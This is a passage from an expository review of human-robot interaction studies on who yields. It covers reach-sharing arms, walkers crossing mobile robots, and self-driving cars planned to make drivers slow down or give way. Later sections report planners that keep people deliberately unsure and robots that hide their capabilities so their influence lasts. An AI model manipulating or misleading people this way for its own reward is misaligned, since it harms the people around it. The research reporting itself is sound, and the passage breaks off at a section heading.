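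Suppose diamond A is nearest to both the person and the robot, and B is next nearest. The reactive robot sets off for A before it has enough evidence of her plan. She is also heading for A, sees the robot coming, and turns towards B. By now the robot has inferred from her first movement that she wants A, so it turns towards B as well. Each has given way to a plan the other has just dropped. The naive robot would have gone for A, leaving B for her.

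Something similar happened in the researchers' simulations while they were designing the proactive robot. They first tried to make it courteous by having it disturb as little as possible its estimates of how likely the person was to want each diamond, but the robot and the person both kept switching targets. Their behaviour settled only when the researchers had the robot protect the person's single most likely choice.

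The extra hesitation explains only part of the difference in score. Even if the person had collected all 15.2 diamonds, an extra quarter of a second on each would add up to less than 4 seconds, about 8% of a 45-second game, but the shortfall was about 20%. The rest of the shortfall presumably came from the robot, which passed over the diamonds nearest to it and may have changed course on the way.

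The naive robot's advantage also depended on having a partner who would give way. Pandya and colleagues paired the robots with two kinds of artificial partner in 100 simulated games of 30 seconds each. One kind worked out where the robot was going and chose the closest remaining diamond. Together, this partner and the naive robot collected 7.7 diamonds on average, compared with 4.8 with the reactive robot. The other kind never changed its target, and the average was 3.2 diamonds with the naive robot and 6.4 with the reactive one. The real participants did better with the naive robot, which suggests that most of them were willing to give way.

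People hesitated less with the naive robot than with the reactive one, but they said they changed their plans more often. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.7 to the statement that they often changed their first choice of diamond because of the naive robot, and 1.7 for the reactive one. They also thought the reactive robot took much more account of what they wanted. Ten people ranked the proactive robot first, seven the reactive one and four the naive one, even though the naive robot scored best when working with people.

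It is less clear whether people learned any of this, because the published results are averages over all four games. People may have needed several games to work out the naive robot's rule, or they may have grasped it within seconds.

The continually adapting robot at the gift-wrapping table also reacted to people, yet they waited less for it than for the fixed one. The results may differ from those of the diamond game because each decision lasted longer. Tying a bow takes many seconds, so the robot had time to see which box the person had chosen and act while that choice still held. In the diamond game, the pair collected a diamond every two or three seconds, and an estimate that was half a second late was often useless. This explanation fits Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, in which people did better when the machine responded fast enough for them to lead it. If it is right, a robot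 is hardest to work with when its reactions make it difficult to predict but come too slowly for people to lead it.

Changes of course can be unpleasant as well as slow. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a worker may become anxious when a robot alters its path to avoid her and then approaches, because she doesn't know where it is going next. Their remedy was a device that vibrates to signal the robot's planned path. Hayne, Luo and Berenson, in *Considering Avoidance and Consistency in Motion Planning for Human-Robot Manipulation*, instead changed how the robot moves. Their planner penalises both paths through space that the person has used before and paths that differ from the robot's earlier ones, so the robot gives the person room but repeats itself enough for her to learn its usual paths.

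### A second attempt that goes worse than the first

The counting model of learning predicts that a person's expectations move steadily towards what a fixed robot does, but real learning can go backwards first. In *It Gets Worse Before it Gets Better*, Jensen, Fischer and colleagues (2017) filmed 36 people putting together a child's stool with the help of an industrial robot. The robot fetched the four legs one at a time and handed them over, so each person went through the same steps four times in about five minutes. Nobody told participants how to instruct the robot, so they had to work out how to indicate which leg they wanted and where they wanted it.

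After lifting a leg, the robot stopped until the person signalled for it. In the transcribed example, the person reached for the first leg after 0.9 seconds. The second time, she waited 5.9 seconds before holding out her hand. The third and fourth times, she waited 1.7 seconds. Almost all the participants had similar trouble in the second round.

Jensen and colleagues argue that people expected the robot to have learned from the first handover, as a human helper would have. After showing it once what to do with a leg, they waited for it to continue by itself. But the robot was waiting for the same signal as before, so neither moved. Once people realised that the robot did not adapt, they went back to signalling and the pauses became shorter.

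The evidence comes from a close reading of the videos, and the published timings are from a single example, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The explanation is also inferred from the pauses, and someone might hesitate in the second round for other reasons, such as watching more carefully once the novelty has worn off. The pattern still matters for measuring learning, because comparing only the first two rounds would suggest that practice makes people slower, while comparing only the second and fourth would suggest rapid improvement. Neither comparison would show that the person in the example was still slower at the end than on her first attempt.

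Ratings can be just as uneven. In *Becoming Team Members*, a study of people and a robot learning a task together, participants did eight runs and rated after each one how smoothly the collaboration had gone. The ratings started fairly high, fell in the second and third runs, rose in the next two, dipped again in the sixth and then recovered. The robot was learning too, so a dip might reflect a change in its behaviour rather than a mistaken expectation. In the stool experiment the robot's behaviour was fixed, so any change over the four rounds had to come from the person.

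### Training an arm to retreat

In all these experiments, engineers wrote the rules that determined whether the robot gave way. Many newer robots instead learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, most of which have no people in them. A robot trained on these recordings may not learn to yield, because nobody ever reached across its path. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assembled 164 hours of demonstrations in which a person shares the table with a pair of robot arms. An operator controlled the arms remotely with virtual-reality hand controllers. Whenever the arms were about to hit the person or something she was holding, the operator had to pull them back, so that the robot would learn to yield by default.

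In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators stopped the arms where they were when the person approached, and the robot trained on those recordings often collided with her. When the researchers told the operators to pull the arms back instead, the trained robot learned to avoid her. A stopped arm may still be in the way, and a retreat may also be easier to learn because it looks different from an ordinary pause in the work.

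The researchers used the recordings to train two existing models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They tested both models on sorting waste and packing boxes, and counted a conflict each time the person's arm entered the space where the robot was working. With π0.5, the robot retreated in all 92 conflicts. With GR00T N1.6, it retreated in 89% of conflicts in the sorting task and 95% in the packing task. Versions trained on the same tasks without a person present collided with people far more often. When two people took turns beside the π0.5 robot, it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both failures occurred when the two people moved at the same time, which the training recordings did not include.

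The π0.5 robot yielded but did not always complete its own job, succeeding in 13 of 20 sorting trials and 17 of 20 packing trials. The researchers did not report how much time it lost by retreating, so that loss cannot be compared with the fixed robot's 18-second advantage at the gift-wrapping table. It retreated about twice in each sorting trial and three times in each packing trial, so the loss could be considerable in a busier workspace.

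A decisive retreat might also spare people the hesitation that the reactive robot caused in the diamond game, because it shows at once who is going first. The HABIT trials could not test this, because the researchers made them repeatable by having one trained operator do all the standard trials and pick up the objects in a preset order. The robot was therefore adapting to a person with a fixed plan. Someone free to choose might learn that the arms always pull back, and start reaching across them whenever she liked.

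## Walking across the path of a robot that does not react

A person at a workbench can watch a robot arm for several minutes before deciding whether to reach across it. Someone whose path crosses a mobile robot's has a few seconds to decide whether to go first, and may never have seen the robot before. She can also yield without stopping, by slowing a little or curving behind the robot. Idle time does not measure this, so researchers who study walking work out, from moment to moment, which of the two will pass first.

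### A robot crossing a gymnasium

Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, asked seven volunteers to walk across a gymnasium through a gap between two high walls, which hid a wheeled robot until they reached the gap. The robot was 1.42 metres tall, weighed 25 kilograms and drove straight across each volunteer's path at a steady 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace. The researchers measured each volunteer's speed before the gap and timed the robot to reach the crossing point at the same moment as the volunteer, or up to 0.6 seconds earlier or later.

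At each instant, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their present speed and direction. They gave this distance a plus sign if the person would reach the crossing point first and a minus sign if the robot would. Suppose a woman is 2.8 metres from the crossing point and the robot, approaching at right angles, is 3.2 metres from it, with both moving at 1.4 metres per second. She would get there first, but their centres would pass only 0.28 metres apart, giving a signed distance of +0.28. They would probably collide, as each is more than 0.4 metres wide. The robot never changes speed or direction, so only she can change the distance. If she speeds up to 1.8 metres per second, it becomes +0.81 and she passes safely in front. If she slows to 0.9, it becomes −0.62 and the robot goes first.

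In 70 of the 243 trials, or 29%, the person was set to pass first when the robot reached full speed but ended up giving way. Nobody who was set to pass second ended up going first. The 29% understates how often people gave up a narrow lead, because it includes 69 trials in which the robot was ahead from the start and about 60 in which the person was far enough ahead to keep walking. In the other 111 trials, the person led by less than about a metre and gave way 63% of the time.

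Two people whose paths cross usually keep the order they start with. Whoever is ahead speeds up slightly and the other slows down, so neither has to adjust much. Changing the order takes more effort. When people gave up a lead to the robot, the signed distance typically went from +0.29 to −0.58 metres, about twice the adjustment they made when the robot was already ahead.

They had not simply misjudged who was ahead, since such mistakes would have led to switches in both directions. Vassallo and colleagues also saw no physical reason for the change of order. In the example, though, going first requires a very brisk walk, so some people may have slowed down because it was easier. Passing behind is also safer if the robot does something unexpected, because a person crossing in front depends on it not speeding up.

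The researchers suggested that passing in front of the robot felt dangerous, for three possible reasons. People did not know how it worked or where it was going. They had little experience with such machines and could not count on the cooperation they expect from other walkers. The robot also looked heavy enough to hurt their legs.

### The same robot, programmed to avoid people

The experiment could not show whether people yielded because the robot did not react or just because it was a robot. *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with ten volunteers and the same model of robot, again in a gymnasium. This time the robot was human-aware and adjusted its path as another walker would. Two metres before the crossing point, it turned to pass behind the person if she was ahead and in front of her if she was not.

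| | Robot keeps its course | Robot avoids people |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 243 | 279 |
| Person starts ahead and passes first | 104 (43%) | 144 (52%) |
| Person starts ahead but gives way | 70 (29%) | 22 (8%) |
| Person starts behind and gives way | 69 (28%) | 110 (39%) |
| Person starts behind but passes first | 0 | 3 (1%) |

People who started ahead gave way in 13% of trials with the human-aware robot, compared with 40% with the fixed one. The starting positions differed somewhat between the experiments, so comparing similar leads is fairer. People generally gave way to the fixed robot if their lead was below about 0.8 metres, but with the human-aware robot they stayed ahead in 94% of trials where their lead was between 0.39 and 0.74 metres. Vassallo and colleagues concluded that people treat a robot much like another walker if it follows the same rules.

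People therefore did not yield just because the robot was a machine, which suggests that they yielded because its behaviour was fixed. But the instructions also changed between the experiments. In the first, the researchers told people that an obstacle would be moving beyond the gap. In the second, they described it as a robot that could get in the way, which the researchers took to mean that it could adapt its path. People may have kept their lead because of this description. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have given everyone the same instructions and randomly assigned them to one robot or the other.

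The human-aware robot also helped to preserve the crossing order. Its turn widened the existing gap, so if a person with a small lead hesitated, the robot could still pass behind her. With the fixed robot, she would have lost the lead if she hesitated. People may have been almost equally wary of both robots, but a moment's wariness was less likely to make them yield to the human-aware one.

### Caution or learned yielding

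Neither paper breaks the results down by trial, so it is unclear whether people yielded from the first crossing or started later. The totals are weak evidence that the yielding was not confined to the first few times the robot surprised people. With the fixed robot, each person gave up a lead ten times on average in about 35 crossings, though one or two people could account for most of these cases.

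People who give way to a robot out of caution, because it is unfamiliar, should do so less with practice, whereas people who learn that it never yields should give way more. The difference matters outside the laboratory because a passer-by who meets a delivery robot once can only be cautious, while a worker who meets it every day can learn to give way.

People would not necessarily learn to yield to the robot in the gymnasium. When the workbench arm always moves into the contested spot, a person can do no better than wait. The gymnasium robot always kept its speed, but it did not always reach the crossing point first. Once a person knows that it will neither speed up nor turn towards her, her best response is to go ahead if she can get clear in time and to yield otherwise. Learning how this robot behaves should therefore make her less likely to give way when she would reach the crossing point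 first.

If people gave way just as often in their last ten crossings as in their first ten, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation and fear of injury a better one. If they gave way more often in the last ten, they would have learned a habit of yielding even though the robot's movements did not require it. The gymnasium recordings would be enough to check this, since they include each person's path on every trial.

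### Telling people who goes first

People may stay cautious around a robot even when they know how it will behave. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) used a small wheeled robot that crossed people's paths in a room. They first recorded four people walking with the robot, which slowed down for them in one condition and ignored them in the other. People knew in advance which to expect, but the researchers noticed that they still tended not to cut in front of the robot, especially when they thought it had priority.

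In the main experiment, 12 people made 20 crossings in each of three sessions. On half of the crossings the robot gave priority to the person, and on the other half it put more weight on its own progress. The order was mixed, so nobody could learn a rule such as "this robot always yields". In one session, the robot avoided collisions without predicting what the person would do. In another, it predicted how the person would respond to its movements, so it slowed down earlier when they had priority. In the third, it made the same predictions and could also signal through a device the person wore. Three short vibrations meant the person had priority, and one long vibration meant the robot did.

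The table shows how often people passed in front of the robot in the last ten crossings of each session. It leaves out the first ten because they were for training, and after each one the researchers told people who had had priority.

| | Person has priority | Robot has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions only | 33% | 55% |
| Predicts the person's response | 72% | 50% |
| Predicts and can signal | 94% | 11% |

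People passed in front of the simplest robot less often when they had priority than when they didn't. It slowed down so late that they thought it would not yield, and most of them decided based on how far away it had started. With the signals, they nearly always made the choice that matched the robot's plan. They also took shorter paths and rated their trust in the robot at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for the simplest robot.

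A vibration on the body was enough to get people to walk in front of the robot, so fear of injury can't have been the main obstacle. With a small robot at least, much of people's caution seems to come from not knowing what it will do. This gives some support to the first reason Vassallo and colleagues suggested. A robot that is not going to yield can therefore help people avoid a clash by making this clear, although they still have to wait.

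Che and colleagues also report that most people started the sessions cautiously, keeping their distance, and adapted within a few crossings. When the robot could signal, most soon trusted its signals. When it relied on movement alone, bolder people found out sooner that it would slow down for them, because they were more willing to cut in front of it. Timid people kept back or let it go first. The robot did not wait for people who were far away, so it sometimes carried on even when they had priority, which gave them no reason to become less cautious.

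These timid walkers were much like the person at the workbench who never finds out that the new arm would give way to her. They first yielded out of caution about an unfamiliar robot, but the robot's response made yielding look like the right choice. Someone who watched only the last few crossings could easily have mistaken their yielding for a habit learned from an assertive robot.

### When the robot is small and slow

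A robot that keeps its course may delay people little if they can easily tell where it is going. Day and Karamouzas (2023), in *A Study in Zucker*, compared three ways of steering a robot through a university lobby. The robot was 42 centimetres tall and moved at no more than half a metre per second. One version drove in a straight line at constant speed. The other two anticipated collisions, one by calculating how soon it would hit someone and adjusting its course, and the other by steering as it had learned to through trial and error. Six people took part, in groups of three, and did not know that the robot's behaviour could vary.

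The researchers measured people's speed, travel time, deviation from a straight path, and how often they came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. They found no significant differences between the three robots in any of the four arrangements of starting points and goals that they analysed, although they had expected the two anticipating robots to get in people's way less than the straight-moving one.

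They then compared each robot with having no robot in the lobby. In one arrangement, all three robots significantly reduced people's efficiency. In another, only the two anticipating robots did, and in a third, only the one that calculated collision times. In the fourth, where the robot crossed people's paths at right angles, only the straight-moving robot did. With that robot, people took 12.1 seconds on average to reach their goals, compared with about 11 seconds with either anticipating robot and 10.5 seconds with no robot. Because so few people took part, a significant result for one robot and not for another is weak evidence that the two differ.

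Day and Karamouzas think that an anticipating robot can confuse people, because they try to guess its movements while it tries to predict theirs. They argue that people realise the straight-moving robot won't react, and so make small adjustments well in advance. Similarly, people in the diamond game hesitated less with the naive robot than with the reactive one. But this explanation does not fit the right-angled crossing, the arrangement most like the one in the gymnasium. People's speeds there also varied about four times as much with the straight-moving robot as with the one that had learned to steer, so a few people may have slowed sharply or stopped to let the straight-moving robot pass while others hardly changed pace.

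The lobby experiment also provides evidence about fear. The researchers estimated how strongly people avoid a collision from how rarely they came within a given time of one. Between two people, avoidance becomes overwhelming in the last third of a second before a collision, but with the small robot it levelled off. The researchers attributed this to the robot being slow and unintimidating, and warned that people may react differently to larger or faster machines. The robot in the gymnasium was more than three times as tall and nearly three times as fast, so fear of being hit is a more plausible reason for yielding there. People can also become bolder if they believe someone will step in to prevent a collision, as in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), where some pedestrians deliberately tested the operator who could stop the vehicle.

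### What happens when people meet the robot again

Few of these experiments followed people from one encounter to the next. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (Sakamoto and Takeuchi, 2026) did so in virtual reality. A robot stood in the middle of a ring of poles and offered people objects. In each trial, people walked ten times on a treadmill, eight times to a pole and twice to an object the robot was holding. The robot had no information about where they were going, and they had to pass close to it to reach a pole.

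The robot used a person's movements to estimate whether she wanted contact, and adjusted its readiness to approach accordingly. The researchers call the speed of this adjustment "consideration". At the lowest setting, 0.001, the robot closed a thousandth of the gap between its readiness and the person's apparent wishes at each update. If her wishes stayed the same, it would have closed about 10% of the gap after 100 updates, compared with 63% at the highest setting, 0.01. The least considerate robot adjusted so slowly that it kept approaching people who were plainly trying to get past, which made its behaviour close to fixed.

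Twenty-three students completed 54 trials in total. The researchers measured avoidance by how far people's direction of movement deviated from the direction of the pole. The deviation averaged about 17 degrees with the least considerate robot, significantly more than the 12 or 13 degrees with the others, one of which wandered at random.

The researchers had also predicted that people would increasingly avoid the least considerate robot over the ten journeys, and this appeared to happen. They estimated a 96% probability that avoidance increased, compared with 72% and 37% for the two more considerate settings and 77% for the wandering robot.

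This is the most direct evidence here that people adapt to a robot that does not accommodate them by keeping further out of its way, but it is not strong. It rests on 11 trials with the least considerate robot, and the figure for the wandering robot suggests that people may have taken slightly wider paths over time even when the robot did not pursue them. Sakamoto and Takeuchi write that a fuller statistical analysis is needed to support the claim. People were also avoiding a robot that came after them, which is different from learning to let a robot with its own destination go first.

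Virtual reality may also exaggerate people's caution. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), people pressed a trigger whenever they felt threatened by a driverless industrial vehicle. When it passed them most aggressively, they signalled a threat for 6.4 seconds on average in virtual reality and 3.8 seconds in a real encounter. In real encounters, the signals were strongest as the vehicle began to steer round the person, while in virtual reality they continued throughout the trial.

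If caution comes from unfamiliarity, people should become calmer as they learn how a robot moves. In another virtual-reality experiment, Matsubara, Tamura and colleagues studied people's emotions and bodily responses as they avoided a mobile robot (Toyohashi University of Technology, 2026). People found unpredictable movements unpleasant and arousing. A robot with fixed behaviour should have an advantage here, because people can learn to predict its movements even if it never makes room for them.

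However, *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) reports a corridor experiment in which people did not become more comfortable with practice. Thirty-two volunteers each walked towards an oncoming robot five times and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The average was 3.84 after the first encounter and 3.81 after the fifth. Comfort fell from 4.25 to 3.81 among people who met a robot moving at 1.4 metres per second and rose from 3.44 to 3.81 among those who met one moving at 2.8 metres per second, but neither trend was statistically significant. Most of the volunteers already knew mobile robots, so they may have felt little unease to begin with.

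An operator secretly steered the robot in the corridor around people, who believed it was moving by itself. Its behaviour was therefore not fixed, and people had no reason to learn to keep clear. Steady comfort ratings also do not show that people's behaviour stayed the same. Jafari and colleagues found that people generally felt more comfortable when the robot stayed further away, with the sharpest change at about half a metre. Someone who faced a robot that never moved aside could therefore keep their comfort steady by giving it a little more room each time.

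## A car that pushes in, and drivers who stop yielding

A pedestrian loses almost nothing by giving a robot a little more room in a corridor, but a driver who brakes for a car that has pushed in front of her loses time, and she may be able to overtake it instead. In experiments with such cars, people gave way at first but did so less as they got to know the car.

### Planning around the driver's reaction

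Planners for self-driving cars have traditionally predicted where other drivers are going and kept out of their way. This makes the cars defensive, and drivers can take advantage of them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead had the car work out how a driver would react to each movement it might make. They treated the encounter as a Stackelberg game in which the car leads and the driver follows:

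u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The starting positions and speeds of both cars are x. The car's plan, u_R, and the driver's plan, u_H, are short sequences of steering and acceleration commands. The rewards, R_R and R_H, are numbers that measure how well things turn out for the car and for the driver. The second line gives the driver's best response to any plan of the car's. The first line gives the plan that is best for the car, given the driver's response.

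Suppose the car's reward is minus the square of the driver's speed. If the car stays in its lane, the model predicts she will continue at 30 metres per second, which gives the car a reward of −900. If it merges in front of her, the model predicts she will brake to 22 to avoid a crash, which gives it −484. The second reward is higher, so the car merges.

The researchers estimated what drivers want by recording people in a driving simulator and applying inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. They then tested the planner on ten licensed drivers. When the car's reward included slowing the driver down, it merged in front of them, and people drove significantly slower than with a car that lacked this incentive. When its reward depended on moving the driver sideways, it blocked two lanes and people moved towards the third. At a junction it backed up slightly,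 and significantly more people went first.

Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, told Nextgov in *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* that backing up prompts the other driver to go because the car is clearly not moving forward. The planner had learned from motorway driving that people speed up when they have more space.

The method uses a simple model of the driver. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) assumes that the driver can foresee the car's plan over the next moments and responds as well as possible, without trying to influence the car in return. She explains that solving the full game between car and driver would take too long, and that people don't solve games in everyday tasks anyway. The model also gives every driver the same goals, so it predicts the same reaction to the same situation on the fiftieth meeting as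 on the first. Sadigh acknowledges that it would not work well in adversarial situations.

She later relaxed the assumption that all drivers are alike. A second version of the car nudged towards a driver's lane and used the driver's reaction to estimate whether they were paying attention. In a test with eight people, it distinguished attentive drivers from distracted ones more accurately than a version that only watched them. But the second version still assumed that the driver's goals stayed the same whatever the car did.

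Other researchers questioned the car's goals. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) uses the 2016 formulation as a "selfish baseline", because the car maximises only its own reward and the driver takes the car's plan as given. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) keeps the leader-and-follower structure, but the car also tries to minimise the inconvenience it causes the driver.

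### Thirty-six meetings with the same car

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* tests the assumption that drivers always respond the same way. The researchers used the same kind of planner and treated each meeting as a separate game, so the car learned nothing about the driver and kept trying the same manoeuvres. The car's reward at each moment was −v − 10c, where v is the driver's speed and c is 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The driver's score was v − 100c, with a further penalty for leaving the road.

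As long as nobody crashed or left the road, the driver lost whatever the car gained. The researchers motivate this with the example of a car that keeps other drivers below the speed limit. But the formula contains no speed limit, so the car gained by slowing down anyone, even a driver who was already going slowly.

People encountered the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online users watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got. Everyone could see their score, and the order of the settings varied from person to person.

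| | Online users: passing, last meeting compared with first | Simulator drivers: distance, last meeting compared with first |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | more often (p < 0.001) | further (p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | more often (p < 0.001) | further (p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | no significant change (p = 0.248) | further (p < 0.001) |

The car got people to yield at first, but they learned to ignore or avoid it, for instance by changing lanes and passing on the other side. In the roundabout, online users rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car's influence could not decline much.

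Simulator drivers, however, travelled further with practice in the roundabout too, and the statistical evidence for improvement was strongest there. The two measures may have captured different behaviour. An online user could only yield or pass, whereas a simulator driver who went first but hesitated would travel less far than one who drove straight through.

The simulator drivers might also have got further because they had become better drivers. The researchers tried to prevent this by having them practise without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores. But nobody drove alongside a car that wasn't trying to slow them down, so the researchers can't completely rule out this explanation. Steering skill can't explain why the online users changed, though, since they only picked an option from a menu.

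### Making the car harder to anticipate

If people avoid a car's influence by learning what it will do, the car might keep that influence by being harder to predict. The researchers tried three changes to the planner. The simplest added random noise to the car's steering and acceleration, within limits meant to prevent collisions. Another rewarded the car for following a path unlike its earlier ones.

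The remaining change, which they called belief entropy, rewarded the car for keeping the driver unsure whether it would try to avoid a collision. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit if she thinks the car is equally likely to avoid her or not, and 0.47 bits if she is 90% sure either way. The planner predicts what she will believe at the next meeting and adds a multiple of that belief's entropy to the car's reward. The car may therefore accept a worse result now to keep her unsure later.

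The researchers first tested all three changes on simulated drivers. Some copied how the real participants had driven in their first four or last four highway meetings. Others expected the car to repeat its average path from the last three meetings. With every kind of simulated driver, the belief-entropy car held the driver back significantly more than the original car or the noisy one.

Of the three changes, the researchers tested only belief entropy on people in this study, using a drone instead of a car. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone flew across their path. The drone was rewarded for crossing quickly, but it reversed if the person insisted on going first. The original version always gave way when the person came within a certain distance. The belief-entropy version switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer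 one. Each person crossed paths with each version 25 times.

The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing than the predictable one. People insisted on going first more often as they became familiar with the predictable drone. It spent more time reversing in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09), so this is only weak evidence that its influence faded.

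It is also unclear how much of the other drone's success came from being unpredictable. A predictable drone that always used the shorter distance would also reverse less often, but the researchers didn't test one. The main comparison also treated hundreds of crossings by the same 11 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

### A model of a driver who changes

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, went on to build a planner that expects people to adapt. They also defined influence formally. Suppose the robot and the person each start with a policy, or rule for choosing actions. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

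1. The robot's expected total reward is higher than under its initial policy.
2. The person follows a different policy with the new robot policy than she did at first.

At the workbench, an arm that switches from always waiting to always going influences the person if she learns to wait for it, because its time then falls from 7 seconds to 4. If she keeps clear but the arm gains nothing, her behaviour has changed without the arm influencing her in this sense. Sagheb and colleagues describe influence as intentional, but neither condition refers to intention, so an arm can meet both even if its designers never thought about influencing anyone. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the person ends up better or worse off.

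The planner represents the person by two quantities that the robot can't observe directly. One, called z, is her current strategy, such as driving aggressively or defensively. The other, φ, is the set of rules by which she changes strategy. The robot's actions affect both:

next z = g_s(situation, robot's action, person's action, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(situation, robot's action, person's action, φ)

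Suppose a driver's rule is to slow down when the car merges in front of her, but after several merges her rule becomes to speed up and block it. Earlier methods either let z change but held φ constant, or left both out, so they could not anticipate the new rule. The new planner updates the probabilities of a range of values for z and φ as it observes her driving, and chooses actions partly for their effect on later meetings. Solving this exactly takes too much computing in all but simple cases, so the researchers approximated the solution by random sampling.

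One of the simulated drivers shows why it can help a car to hold back. This driver responds to the car at first, but if the car has merged in front in more than three of their last six meetings, the driver starts to act as the leader and expects the car to respond. After a crash, the driver goes back to following. A car that merges every time triggers the switch to leading at its fourth merge, while one that merges every other time never triggers it. Over 100 meetings with such drivers, the new planner slowed them more than the Stackelberg planner did and had fewer collisions.

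The paper presents the drone experiment again, now describing the unpredictable drone as a simplified version of the new planner. The new user study involved 20 people in a driving simulator. Each person did 30 highway trials and 30 intersection trials with each of three cars (the original Stackelberg car, a noisy version of it and the new car), or 180 trials in total.

All three cars slowed people down or made them yield at first. People then found ways around the original and noisy cars, but the new car kept its influence, and people made significantly less progress with it in both settings. The new car also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

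The noisy car's failure suggests that small variations in movement aren't enough. Noise changes the details of how a car merges, but a driver who knows it will merge can still prepare to pass. People rated the new car as harder to predict than either of the others, and said it made them change their driving more. The 30 meetings in each setting followed one another without a break, so the study doesn't show whether the influence would last through weeks of commuting, when drivers might learn how this car behaves too.

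Sagheb and colleagues warn that robots will harm the people around them if the robots' influence is "left unregulated and uncontrolled". For example, cars that keep merging in front of human drivers may make those drivers more aggressive on the road. The researchers also point to recommendation systems that have changed people's long-term preferences, often to their detriment.

Their remedy is for the robot to predict its long-term effect on people and take that into account, but only to increase its own reward. The car in the simulator was rewarded for slowing drivers and avoiding collisions, so drivers' anger would influence its actions only if it affected their speed or led to a crash. The experiments paired one robot with one person, and the researchers note that it is unclear how well the method would work with several people at once.

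### Hiding what a robot can do

Withholding information can be useful even when the robot and the person want the same thing. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies teams that share a single reward. The robot hides its type, meaning what it can do, but not its aims.

In one of their examples, a person and a robot move together along a line towards one of two blocks. The near block is worth 1 point and the far block 2. They have five moves, and can reach the far block only if the robot is able to move that way. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. Committing to the far block would earn her 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, and the near block earns her 1 for certain, so she heads for the near block. Even a robot that could reach the far block does best to go with her, so she never learns that it could.

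If she could recognise the robot's type from its first move, it would be worth starting towards the far block. The pair could carry on if the robot was capable and would still have time to turn back if it was the other kind, scoring an average of 1.2 points. In the example, she learns too slowly for this to work. More generally, the researchers found that hiding the robot's type was more often optimal when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly, while revealing it was more often optimal in longer interactions.

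In tests of the idea, 30 online participants shared control of a car with a robot for three moves at a time, and 13 people built towers with a robot arm. Both groups scored higher when the robot hid its type. In the tower task, the person and the arm gained points by choosing the same kind of block. The arm that hid its type chose the same block whether or not it could pick up the larger ones, which probably made its choice easier to match.

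This arm was therefore probably easier to anticipate than one that revealed its type, whereas the drone kept its influence by being hard to anticipate. But people who worked with this arm identified its type only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 75% for an arm that revealed it. They built better towers but did not learn whether the arm could do more, which they would need to know to plan a longer job. On average, people did not clearly prefer either arm.

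### Why the yielding did not last

In the pick-and-place pilot, people seem to have learned to wait for an arm that always headed for its goal. The drivers instead yielded less over time, possibly because they were losing their initial caution rather than a habit learned from the car. They gave way in their first meetings with it, before they could have learned how it behaved, and braking is a sensible reaction when an unfamiliar car cuts in. As in the gymnasium, this kind of caution should fade with practice.

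Yielding also lowered the driver's score and benefited the car, which gave her a reason to look for an alternative. But people at the workbench also lost time by waiting. The more important difference may be that drivers could pass the car. Suppose the person at the workbench could reach round the arm in 5 seconds, while waiting takes 7. Once she knew that the arm always went first, her best response would be to reach round it. Knowing how a robot behaves leads people to yield only if yielding is their best response.

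Passing on the other side can't be the whole explanation, because people also yielded less at the intersection, where one driver had to cross first. Drivers there may have learned that the car would avoid a collision if they kept going. The predictable drone did give way when people insisted, and people insisted more often as they got to know it. A robot that starts assertively but then backs down has not made the kind of commitment that Schelling described.

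A simulated crash also has little consequence for the driver. On a real road, where a crash is far worse than a short delay, many more people might keep yielding, just as the person at the workbench would start waiting sooner if a clash took longer. But the mild consequences of a simulated crash can't by themselves explain why drivers behaved differently from people in the pick-and-place pilot, where a safety stop carried no penalty.

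An experiment could separate some of these explanations by closing the other lane in half of the highway trials and programming some of the cars never to give way. If drivers stopped yielding even when they could neither pass the car nor make it give way, the most likely reason would be that a simulated crash has little consequence for them.

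## A car that always gives way, and drivers who take advantage

Drivers can still learn how to get past a defensive car. At the workbench, a wary person began to go first after only two trials with a robot arm that always waited. If drivers learn in the same way, they will push in front of a car that gives way to everyone, and its passengers will lose time at every junction. This is the best argument for making robots assertive, and there is good evidence that people take advantage of a car that backs off.

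### A bridge with room for one car

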